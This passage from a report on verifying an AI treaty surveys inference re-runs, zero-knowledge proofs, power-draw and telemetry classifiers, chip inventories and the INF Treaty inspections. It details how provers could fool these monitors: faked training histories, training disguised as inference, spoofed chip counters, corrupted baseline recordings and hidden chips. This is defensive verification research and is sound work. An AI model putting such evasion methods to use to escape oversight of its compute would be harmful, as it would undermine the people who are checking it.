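The gap is zero if the tokens match. Rounding usually produces small gaps, while the wrong model or settings produce larger or more frequent ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold it set beforehand using runs it knew were honest.

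Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens from each of nine configurations per model. Some configurations were honest but used different chips or software. Others broke the rules, for example by compressing the model's weights to 4 bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method separated 4-bit compression from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, compression of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method also caught provers who adjusted the randomness of their answers to fool a simpler statistical test.

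A second version compares activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a token. The prover sends a compressed fingerprint of them, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression. This takes 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods such as *TOPLOC*, which needed only 258 bytes per 32 tokens. But activations alone cannot show that the model wrote the text, because the prover could write any text, run it through the right model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

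The results were weaker on the 30-billion-parameter model when the verifier had to accept honest runs from several kinds of chips. The standard score then missed a slight increase in randomness, but a different way of combining the gaps detected it. Honest runs on one software package deviated about as much as runs with a compressed working memory, and Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main analysis. They say users must decide whether to accept such differences. Under a treaty, the two sides would have to negotiate how much deviation to allow, and a prover who planned to cheat would ask for a generous limit.

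Most of these tests also concern what a company might do to save money or by accident, rather than to hide a training run. Modern training uses large numbers of a model's own attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and a cheater might pass these off as answers to customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that developers could probably get some rollouts past the taps this way, because existing prototypes leave enough slack.

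### Matching every bit

Cankaya tries to eliminate the slack by making the re-run match exactly. In experiments with unmodified software on Nvidia chips, repeated runs gave identical numbers as long as five conditions stayed the same: the chip model, the weights, the way the model was split across chips, the software versions and the batch size. The exceptions were a few models in compressed integer formats, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it adds one number per step.

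The verifier might not need the same chip as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four Nvidia chips round numbers. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The prover would then need to store only a hash of some numbers from deep inside the model, and the comparison would simply pass or fail.

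Exact matching also lets a verifier use rounding errors as evidence of undeclared work. If the prover secretly adds its own work to a batch of customers' requests, the batch size changes, and the last digits of the customers' results may change with it. But batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek has also released software that gives the same result for any batch size, which is convenient for engineers but removes this evidence. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

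So far this covers inference only, and the imitation program handles a 4-billion-parameter model of a simpler design than most frontier models.

### Re-running training

The idea of re-running samples for treaty verification began with training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep enough information to show how each training run produced those weights. This would include the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. An inspector could start from one checkpoint, re-run a short stretch of training and check whether it led to the next.

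In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed ways to check a developer's claims about training data. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the declared data. This takes much less computation than repeating the training. Their method also has developers commit to the random seed in advance, which prevents them from trying many seeds and keeping one that gives a convenient result.

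Noise is a bigger problem in training than in inference, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. Some training software also adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Exactly repeatable alternatives exist, and according to Cankaya, frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

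Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to pass a partial re-run. For example, a developer might train a model in secret, then construct a false training history whose data steers a declared run toward the same weights. Each stretch might re-run correctly even though the history as a whole never happened. To catch this, someone would have to judge whether anyone would really train on such a dataset.

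### Proofs that need no trusted machine

All of these methods require the verifier's side to run the prover's model, and a company or state will be reluctant to let its best model leave its own facilities. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes machines with no outside connection as a tentative first choice and zero-knowledge proofs, if they become practical, as the second.

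A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. The prover first publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to the model's weights. To prove that the model produced a given answer, the prover expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations that hold only if every step is right. It then condenses them into a short proof that it could not feasibly construct if any equation failed. The verifier checks the proof on an ordinary computer without receiving the weights.

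Such proofs used to be far too slow, and in late 2025 Karvonen and colleagues still called them impractical for production. A year later, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and outside cryptographers built. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds on one H100.

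Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs of each step:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model, for about 16 million requests |
| Generate proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Send a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Check a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

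Proving an answer took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally with 8-bit numbers, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. That makes proving every answer impractical, but proving a sample is practical. For the 3,200 samples in Cankaya's example, at 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could produce the proofs in a little over eight hours, and an ordinary processor could check them in about 15 hours.

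Cankaya has since acknowledged underestimating how soon zero-knowledge proofs would be viable, and now expects them to help remove the need for isolated auditing machines. Verifiers would still need a complete log, because a proof shows only that the committed model produced a given answer. A prover could supply valid proofs for every logged answer while training a forbidden model on its other chips. Constantin mentions that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Regulators would also need taps or some other measure of the chips' total activity to conclude that the chips were doing nothing else.

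No one has shown that FlashProve works for training, which involves additional calculations. If the overhead were the same, proving an entire run at the draft's main cap would take over 70 times as long as the run on the same chips. The verifier would have to sample short stretches of the run, and the problem of false histories would return.

The proof software can also have flaws. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference for the fast one. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same protocol. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. A mistake there should not let a false proof through, since the verifier checks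 every proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

### Which skills this takes

FlashProve is mostly cryptography. Its authors include researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and StarkWare, which develops proof systems. People with only a machine-learning background could not easily replace them. Cankaya is looking for people with experience in networking, hardware, security or entrepreneurship to work on taps.

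Comparing re-runs requires knowing how batch size affects rounding, which kernel the software will choose, and what compression does to a model's scores. Little in the method depends on knowing how to make a model pursue the right goals, although four of *DiFR*'s six authors did most of the work in MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, and another works at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. Engineers who serve models to customers deal with the same numerical behavior every day, and they have commercial reasons to understand it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks. DeepSeek wrote its exact kernels for its own models, and Inference.net, which sells inference, published a related checking method in 2025.

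If the test is what expertise a company engineer would lack, this work is machine-learning engineering. The closest thing to an alignment contribution is the use of activations. Researchers who study the inside of models routinely extract and compare them, while many engineers never do. That gives the researchers a head start, but an engineer could learn to do it within days.

How much an alignment researcher would have to learn depends on the task. One who already runs open models could probably set up a DiFR check within a week, since the code that picks tokens is usually only a few dozen lines long. Imitating a chip's rounding requires knowledge of kernels and chip design that few alignment researchers have and that many machine-learning engineers would also have to learn. Designing a new proof system takes years of training in cryptography.

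AI can speed up some of this work, as it can the search for firmware flaws. Claude helped build FlashProve, and the team wrote the machine-checked proofs partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean would reject an invalid proof, but someone who understands the cryptography still has to check by hand that the theorem is the one a verifier needs.

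## Telling training from inference by outside signals

A verifier that re-runs a computation or checks a proof of it needs the prover's logs and usually some use of the prover's model. Workload classification needs far less access. The verifier infers what kind of work a chip is doing from signals such as power draw, memory use or network traffic, without reading the code, data or weights. A state that would refuse to let foreign inspectors near its best model might therefore accept a meter on its power cable. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish workload classification from compute accounting, which measures only how much a chip has computed, and from detailed checks of what a job contains.

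### The traces that training leaves

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the model's layers process the input in sequence to produce a prediction. A training step adds two phases. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how to change each weight to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update distinguishes training from inference most clearly. The chip's power draw dips during the update, probably because the chip is mostly moving numbers to and from memory.

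During training, the chips in a cluster compute in step and then pause to pool their results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how this makes the whole cluster's power draw rise and fall about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because servers keep adding and removing customers' requests. It also alternates between reading prompts, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, and writing answers, when the chip mostly waits for memory. Training also takes more memory, because the chips have to hold the planned change to each weight and the optimizer's running records as well as the weights.

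The gap in network traffic is enormous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate it for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it mostly on groups of 128 H100s, with each group processing different data. About every 6.2 seconds, each group would have to send out a 2-byte correction for every weight:

(405 × 10⁹) × 2 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 131 billion bytes per second

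If the same 128 chips served customers, they could read about 40,000 tokens per second, and each token fits in 17 bits:

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic between groups as inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting the links between groups, which would both reveal and obstruct large training runs. They allow for methods that might cut training traffic 10,000-fold and arrive at an example limit of 1 megabit per second, which is enough for text but too slow for a large training run. Images and video could exceed this limit. Loading Llama at that speed would also take 75 days, so the prover would need occasional periods of fast access.

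But training methods that tolerate slow links are improving. MIRI describes a 2026 simulation by Robi Rahman in which small, loosely connected clusters passed 10²⁶ FLOP on less than $4 billion of hardware.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell from inference. The model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts. Software scores them, and a training update then makes successful attempts more likely. Generating rollouts is inference, and developers do it with the same software that serves customers, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

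Rollouts can also take up most of a training run. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they use 70% of computing resources when answers may run to 16,000 tokens. In the later runs that *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports, a training step for a model with 8 billion parameters took a median of 462 seconds, of which generation took 373. For a model with 30 billion parameters, generation took 770 of 889 seconds. A verifier who observed the smaller model's run for a few seconds at a random moment would see only inference about four times out of five.

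Continuous monitoring could catch the weight update, which happens roughly every eight minutes, as long as the same chips generate the rollouts and run the update. If the developer generates rollouts on separate chips, those chips never run a backward pass. They are physically doing inference, which counts as training only because the output is later used to update the model, and a power meter cannot show that use. Network traffic offers a clue, since the generating chips need new weights after each update. For the smaller model, at 2 bytes per weight, that is 16 gigabytes every eight minutes, which a server that only answers customers would not need.

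Scher and Thiergart anticipated the problem in 2024, warning that limits on communication might stop working if inference came to account for most of the computation used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that extra computation at inference can substitute for some training. As algorithms improve, highly capable inference also needs less computation, so a rule that identifies it by how much computation it uses will go out of date.

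### Whether a state could afford the disguise

Even for ordinary training, Scher and Thiergart doubted that a classifier would hold up against a government. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's peak speed and inference uses 20%. A prover could slow its training to 20%, and a verifier who looked only at utilization would mistake it for inference. The training would then need twice the time or twice the chips, which a state might gladly accept. At half speed, reaching the main cap in MIRI's draft within 30 days would take 780 H100s, worth about $24 million at the 2025 price, instead of 390.

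Matching one average is easier than matching every signal at once. Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether anyone could control a chip precisely enough to fool a classifier, but thought it somewhat likely. The studies they could cite all assumed that users weren't trying to hide anything.

They also proposed a remedy in which an inspector with temporary access to the code confirms that the chips are doing permitted work and records the signals. Later, without the code, the verifier checks only that the signals still match the recording. The cheater then has to imitate a particular job on particular chips, instead of inference in general.

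### A classifier trained on disguises

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the doubt experimentally in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Every second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Besides training and inference, the runs included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

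A single average would not have been enough to tell training from other work. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training. Rahman and Tajdari therefore described each 30-second window with 166 numbers, many of which measure change over time, such as a rhythm in the power draw. They classified the windows with a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that contained no training.

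Next they acted as both evaders and defenders for five rounds. As evaders, they disguised training by running it less intensively, making it resemble other work or mixing it with inference. As defenders, they retrained the classifier on the results. After the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

A real cheater would not supply examples, so a more informative test leaves one family of disguises out of the classifier's training data and measures accuracy on that family. In this test, average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises the evaders designed without studying the classifier. It was 87% and 43% for the two families they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version.

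Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch: detection rates were at least 99.6%, partly because the chips' exchange of data was hard to hide. This is encouraging because violating the draft's main cap would take hundreds of chips. But the tests used at most eight chips in one machine, all from Nvidia, and the evaders did not write their own low-level chip programs, as a state could.

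All these results assume the readings are genuine. If the prover owns the machine, the prover's software reads the counters and could report invented numbers or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a working system needs a protected way to read the counters, signatures that prevent replay, and secure boot for the monitoring software. They write that the work moves governance "from the ML problem to the hardware security problem".

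One of their side experiments suggests another way to detect disguised workloads. They plugged a desktop computer into an ordinary smart plug and compared its total power use with the power the chip reported. In normal AI work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Under some of the disguises it used 180 to 230 watts, because the main processor was working hard to maintain them, and the chip's counters didn't show this extra power.

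### A model of permitted work only

A sensor outside the chip does not depend on the prover's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia data-center chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data.

The four disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. When the classifier had not been trained on the disguise being tested, it still caught at least 99% of cases for three of them and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the dip during the optimizer update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

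Scher and Thiergart were therefore right that a state could afford the disguise. A 69% slowdown would raise the number of H100s needed from 390 to about 1,270, which would cost some $40 million. But in these tests the evader was usually caught despite accepting that slowdown.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the remedy that Scher and Thiergart had proposed, with no examples of training at all. The study used the same type of chip and probe, and 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and writing answers. The method goes like this:

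1. Cut the recordings into five-second windows and describe each with 25 numbers, mostly about how the current fluctuates.
2. Fit a statistical model to windows of permitted work, so that it gives a high score to anything unusual.
3. Take separate recordings of permitted work and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of their windows exceed.
4. Raise an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

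The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 that counted. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the others was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

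The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. A monitor like that is useless, but the verifier would notice the problem. A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If the prover secretly trains while the inspector records, the method treats training as normal or sets the threshold too high to catch it. The monitor then misses hidden training but, like a working monitor, raises no alarm during permitted work. Training in only about 5% of the windows used to set the threshold hid one of the disguised runs completely.

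Kimpson found that running known training to see whether the monitor flags it exposes some broken monitors but not all. With the threshold raised just enough to hide the disguised run, the monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training. The verifier would have to test the monitor with work that looks almost permitted, and also witness the original recording closely enough to rule out training.

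The signals also drift from day to day. In a rough check, comparison with a reference recorded within a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of time windows of the same work on other days. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during non-AI jobs that Kimpson had not declared.

The experiment used one chip, a tiny model with 168 million parameters, and disguises that did not adapt to the monitor. A company that serves dozens of models would have to record every kind of permitted work. Neither Kimpson nor Rahman and Tajdari include reinforcement learning in their lists of training types.

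### False alarms across a data center

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare. Suppose a verifier put Kimpson's monitor on each of 100,000 chips and treated every chip separately:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms per hour

If each alarm took five minutes to investigate, about 950 inspectors would have to be at work around the clock.

The true number could be far lower or far higher. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came during that time. The monitor observed the chip answering requests for only 29 minutes and raised no alarm. A test this short cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of up to 6.3 alarms per hour, or 630,000 per hour across 100,000 busy chips.

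Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a similar problem. If it wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows in an honest data center of this size, about 3,060 chips would be under suspicion at any moment, nearly eight times the 390 a cheater needs.

Pooling the signals helps because a large training run involves many chips at once. Suppose the verifier reacts only when at least four of the eight chips in a server raise an alarm within the same minute. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the chance that a given chip raises one in a given minute is 1 in 528. If the chips' errors are independent, the chance for a server is about:

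70 × (1/528)⁴ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here 70 is the number of ways to choose four chips out of eight. With 12,500 servers, the verifier would get about one false alarm every two months, and training that occupied whole servers would still trigger an alarm.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because hot weather, a software update or a new model for customers would change the signals of thousands of chips at once. Someone who knows how data centers run would have to anticipate such causes and measure how often they occur.

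A verifier can also combine the chips' signals by using one meter for the whole building. The combined swing of 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of one chip if they rise and fall in step, but only about 100 times if they fluctuate independently, because most of the fluctuations cancel out. Kimpson and colleagues look for the regular pulse of training with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track a faint signal as its frequency drifts.

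In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of honest recordings. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm in three years for a building checked daily. In small-scale training tests, the disguise raised the computation needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

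None of the power data came from a real data center, though. The hidden run also made up 90% of the AI load in the standard simulation and at least 20% in the others, while a forbidden run on 390 of 100,000 chips would be a far smaller share. The verifier would need separate meters for much smaller parts of the building to find it. Enough energy storage between the chips and the meter could also flatten the pulse entirely.

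Power draw is an even worse guide to how much computation a building has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could rule out. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. A prover can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

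Using measurements on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, they found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) Under the strictest conditions they considered, which include re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. In a large data center, that would still leave room for too much hidden work to enforce MIRI's draft.

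### Which skills this takes

Building the classifiers is the easy part. All three experiments with real chips used standard methods available in free software, and a machine-learning engineer or an alignment researcher who trains models could apply them within days.

Knowing what the sensor has measured is harder. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 samples per second and had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for that rate to capture, so these appeared in the data as false slow ones. This hardly mattered during training. When the chip was idle, though, the false part may have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal, so an idle chip's signature might largely reflect the recording equipment. An electronics engineer would check for this immediately, but someone who has only worked with clean digital data might never think of it.

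Signal processing matters most for the building-wide meter, where the pulse is faint and its rate keeps changing. Every part of the work requires machine-learning engineering, specifically enough knowledge of training methods to tell which signals a training run cannot avoid producing and how much each disguise would slow it. The work also requires an unusual kind of statistics, because the prover influences the data that the verifier uses to set the threshold.

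The last of these closely resembles a method in alignment research, where people train detectors on a model's internal activity to find deception or hidden backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government program on backdoors in AI models, describes one such approach, in which researchers record the outputs of every node in a layer as data passes through, then analyze how often each pattern occurs.

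Alignment researchers' testing habits carry over well to this work. In both fields, a good researcher leaves whole types of attack out of the training data, lets a colleague who knows exactly how the detector works attack it, and distrusts a detector that has stopped raising alarms. Many company engineers have never had to do this, so an alignment researcher might add something here. But specialists in fraud or network intrusion have the same habits and more practice handling large numbers of alarms.

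Knowledge of a model's internals does not help with workload classification, which is meant to avoid inspecting them. A researcher with the weights can rerun the same input and read exact numbers each time, while a verifier with an electrical current probe gets one noisy recording of a machine that someone else controls.

The people who did this work had varied backgrounds. Rahman is at MIRI, Tajdari at the University of Virginia, Gargiulo at Pivotal Research, and Kulp at Intelligence Security Laboratories. Kimpson is at the University of Melbourne's school of mathematics and statistics and at MATS, the alignment training program, and had earlier published on using the same tracking method to search for gravitational waves. Of Kimpson's two co-authors on the power-meter papers, Graham is also at MATS and Baker is in Oxford's engineering department. In Kimpson's case, an alignment program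 gave a signals specialist a new problem rather than teaching signal processing to an alignment researcher.

Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all used chips that the company Amodo Design hosts with measuring equipment, and they have published their recordings. An alignment researcher could therefore start with the statistics and leave the electronics to a colleague, at least until the verifier has to install a probe in a building where the prover wants it to fail.

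## Inspecting sites and counting chips

A verifier can only attach a probe to a chip it knows about, and attestation, network taps and re-runs also depend on a list of declared chips. If a state left 390 H100s off that list, it could use them to reach the main cap in MIRI's draft within 30 days, and monitors on the declared chips would show nothing unusual.

The remedy is mostly low-tech. Each side declares its chips and data centers, and the other sends people to check. MIRI says that inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras, and that governments could start almost immediately with current technology. It recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers don't train AI and the chips come from very few suppliers.

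### Balancing the books

In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, an interview with two policy researchers, Janet Egan compares the task to accounting for nuclear stockpiles. The basic sum is:

expected chips = last count + chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped

If a state had a million chips at the last count, then received 200,000 and scrapped 50,000, inspectors should find 1,150,000. If they find 1,149,000, the missing 1,000 are less than 0.1% of the total, but that many H100s could reach the draft's main cap in 12 days. Data centers replace broken chips all the time, so somebody would have to watch the old ones being destroyed. Otherwise the prover could report working chips as scrap.

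Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. The researcher Tim Fist estimates that there are about 20 million AI chips in the world, and that 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that the chips are where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 inspections a year.

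Inspections can't give confidence that every chip is accounted for. If each inspection examined one chip chosen at random, about 4,600 chips would have to be missing for 10,000 inspections to have a 90% chance of revealing a gap. That many chips would be enough for 11 forbidden runs at once. Inspectors who checked many chips per visit would do better, unless the cheater had taken all the missing chips from a site that nobody visited.

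Inspectors can use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits, which reduces their work. The IAEA uses both, and some of its cameras run around the clock. If the seal on a server rack is intact, an inspector may not need to count that rack again.

These methods help only with chips that are on the register. An inspector can discover a diversion by finding an empty slot where the register lists a chip, but sampling from the register cannot reveal a chip that was never recorded there.

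### Chips that nobody declared

Smuggling estimates give a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of Fist's world total. If they were all as fast as an H100 and someone managed to connect them, a training run on them could reach the draft's main cap in under 40 minutes.

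The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed over ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains hidden. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that the hidden share could be 50% or 90%. For the same known cases, the total would be five times as large at 90% as at 50%.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to map the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. These routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. An analyst doing this work needs to read customs records and recognize a shell company, but needs to know little about what the chips do.

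A treaty would make part of the counting easier by letting inspectors start at the factory. Today a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. But counting at the factory would not find chips already scattered around the world.

The verifier can also look for data centers. Egan says large ones are easy to identify from space, partly because their owners have had little reason to hide them. This may change. The United Arab Emirates is considering building underground because of threats in the region.

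Satellite imagery is more likely to reveal a large violation than a small one. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to conceal. But 390 of them draw only up to 273 kilowatts. Even with cooling and the rest of the servers, they would fit in a factory whose ordinary machines use more power. A satellite analyst would have little chance of noticing them, so the verifier would depend on shipping records, intelligence agencies and informants. MIRI suggests whistleblower programs and interviews with insiders arranged in advance.

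Inspectors also need the right to visit undeclared sites. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, but before the 1991 Gulf War these covered only the sites it declared. After the war, it emerged that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program elsewhere. The IAEA now has broader powers.

### Asking a chip where it is

A chip's internet connection can help reveal its location. For CSET, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways to check where a chip is: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS satellites, the networks the chip connects to, or pings. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

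In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, whatever signed it must be within 300 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

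CSET's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that delay-based methods look feasible and fairly cheap, since they may need only new software, and recommends combining them with a central chip register.

These results are about export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. A treaty needs a more precise location. CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square miles, so a state could move chips from a declared data center to a hidden one across town and still pass the check. A state that had extracted the chip's key could also fake the reply.

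A chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Feldgoise accepts that pings have serious limitations and sees physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases. Inspections between rival states would have to do much more than supplement pings.

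### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

A verifier inspecting a data center that can run both permitted and forbidden jobs faces much the same problem as inspectors did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20. But the factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 also assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Missiles left the factory in canisters inside railcars, and the Soviet Union did not want Americans studying them.

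The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and monitor its gate day and night. To check missiles above a certain length, the United States supplied an X-ray system called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of the second stage while the missile stayed in its railcar. Those two measurements were enough to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25. Fist says the designers chose X-rays because X-rays could reveal the diameter without exposing other parts of the missile's design.

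Fist also credits the scanner with making the treaty possible, but the dates suggest it played a smaller role. Inspections began in July 1988, but the scanner was not in regular use until the end of March 1990, according to the official history of the inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online. For the first 21 months, inspectors relied on visual checks and manual measurements, although the US government always considered the scanner critical.

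Much of the delay came from getting both sides to agree. According to FAS, in June 1989 Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish the building. The Americans had to deliver and test the equipment, and Soviet officials then had to approve it and the operating procedures. In December the two governments signed a memorandum that defined almost everything that happened at the gate, down to how inspectors would patrol the fence. In February 1990, Soviet officials still objected to aspects of X-ray safety, joint operation and the storage of data on magnetic tape.

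On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Soviets refused because they had not agreed that the scanner was ready. The railcar stayed under American observation until March 9, when the factory announced that it was taking the railcar away. Two more missiles left unscanned that day. Peterson cited a paragraph of the treaty's inspection protocol that let inspectors ask for a canister to be opened, and the Soviets opened it.

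According to FAS, the US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days the experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still allowed the scanner to work. Peterson needed more than knowledge of X-rays to get through those nine days. He had to know the inspectors' rights paragraph by paragraph, and he needed a treaty that provided another way to check when the scanner was unavailable.

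### How the inspectors were recruited

Most of the people who built the scanner did not work at the gate. According to *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995), a contractor that supported the US Air Force at Sandia National Laboratory helped develop and test the scanner. When Sandia's engineers and physicists later redesigned another set of treaty equipment with modern parts, they invited US inspectors to try the prototypes, Sandia Lab News reported.

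*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) describes how President Reagan ordered the creation of an inspection agency in January 1988. Planners expected to recruit and train up to 400 people and spend over $120 million a year. About 40 officers and noncommissioned officers arrived in February, along with a few civilians. Some had served in the American missile units that the treaty would affect. Others had helped with the negotiations in Geneva, worked as military attachés in the Soviet Union or trained as Russian linguists. The FBI chose a deputy director for counterintelligence, since every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The agency held mock inspections that spring and began real ones on July 1.

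The Soviet side needed linguists too, and its defense ministry hired a group of recent language graduates to work at Votkinsk, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Every American inspector there took 12-hour shifts monitoring the gate, including Phyllis Sanders, a nurse from an Oakland trauma center who looked after the team's health.

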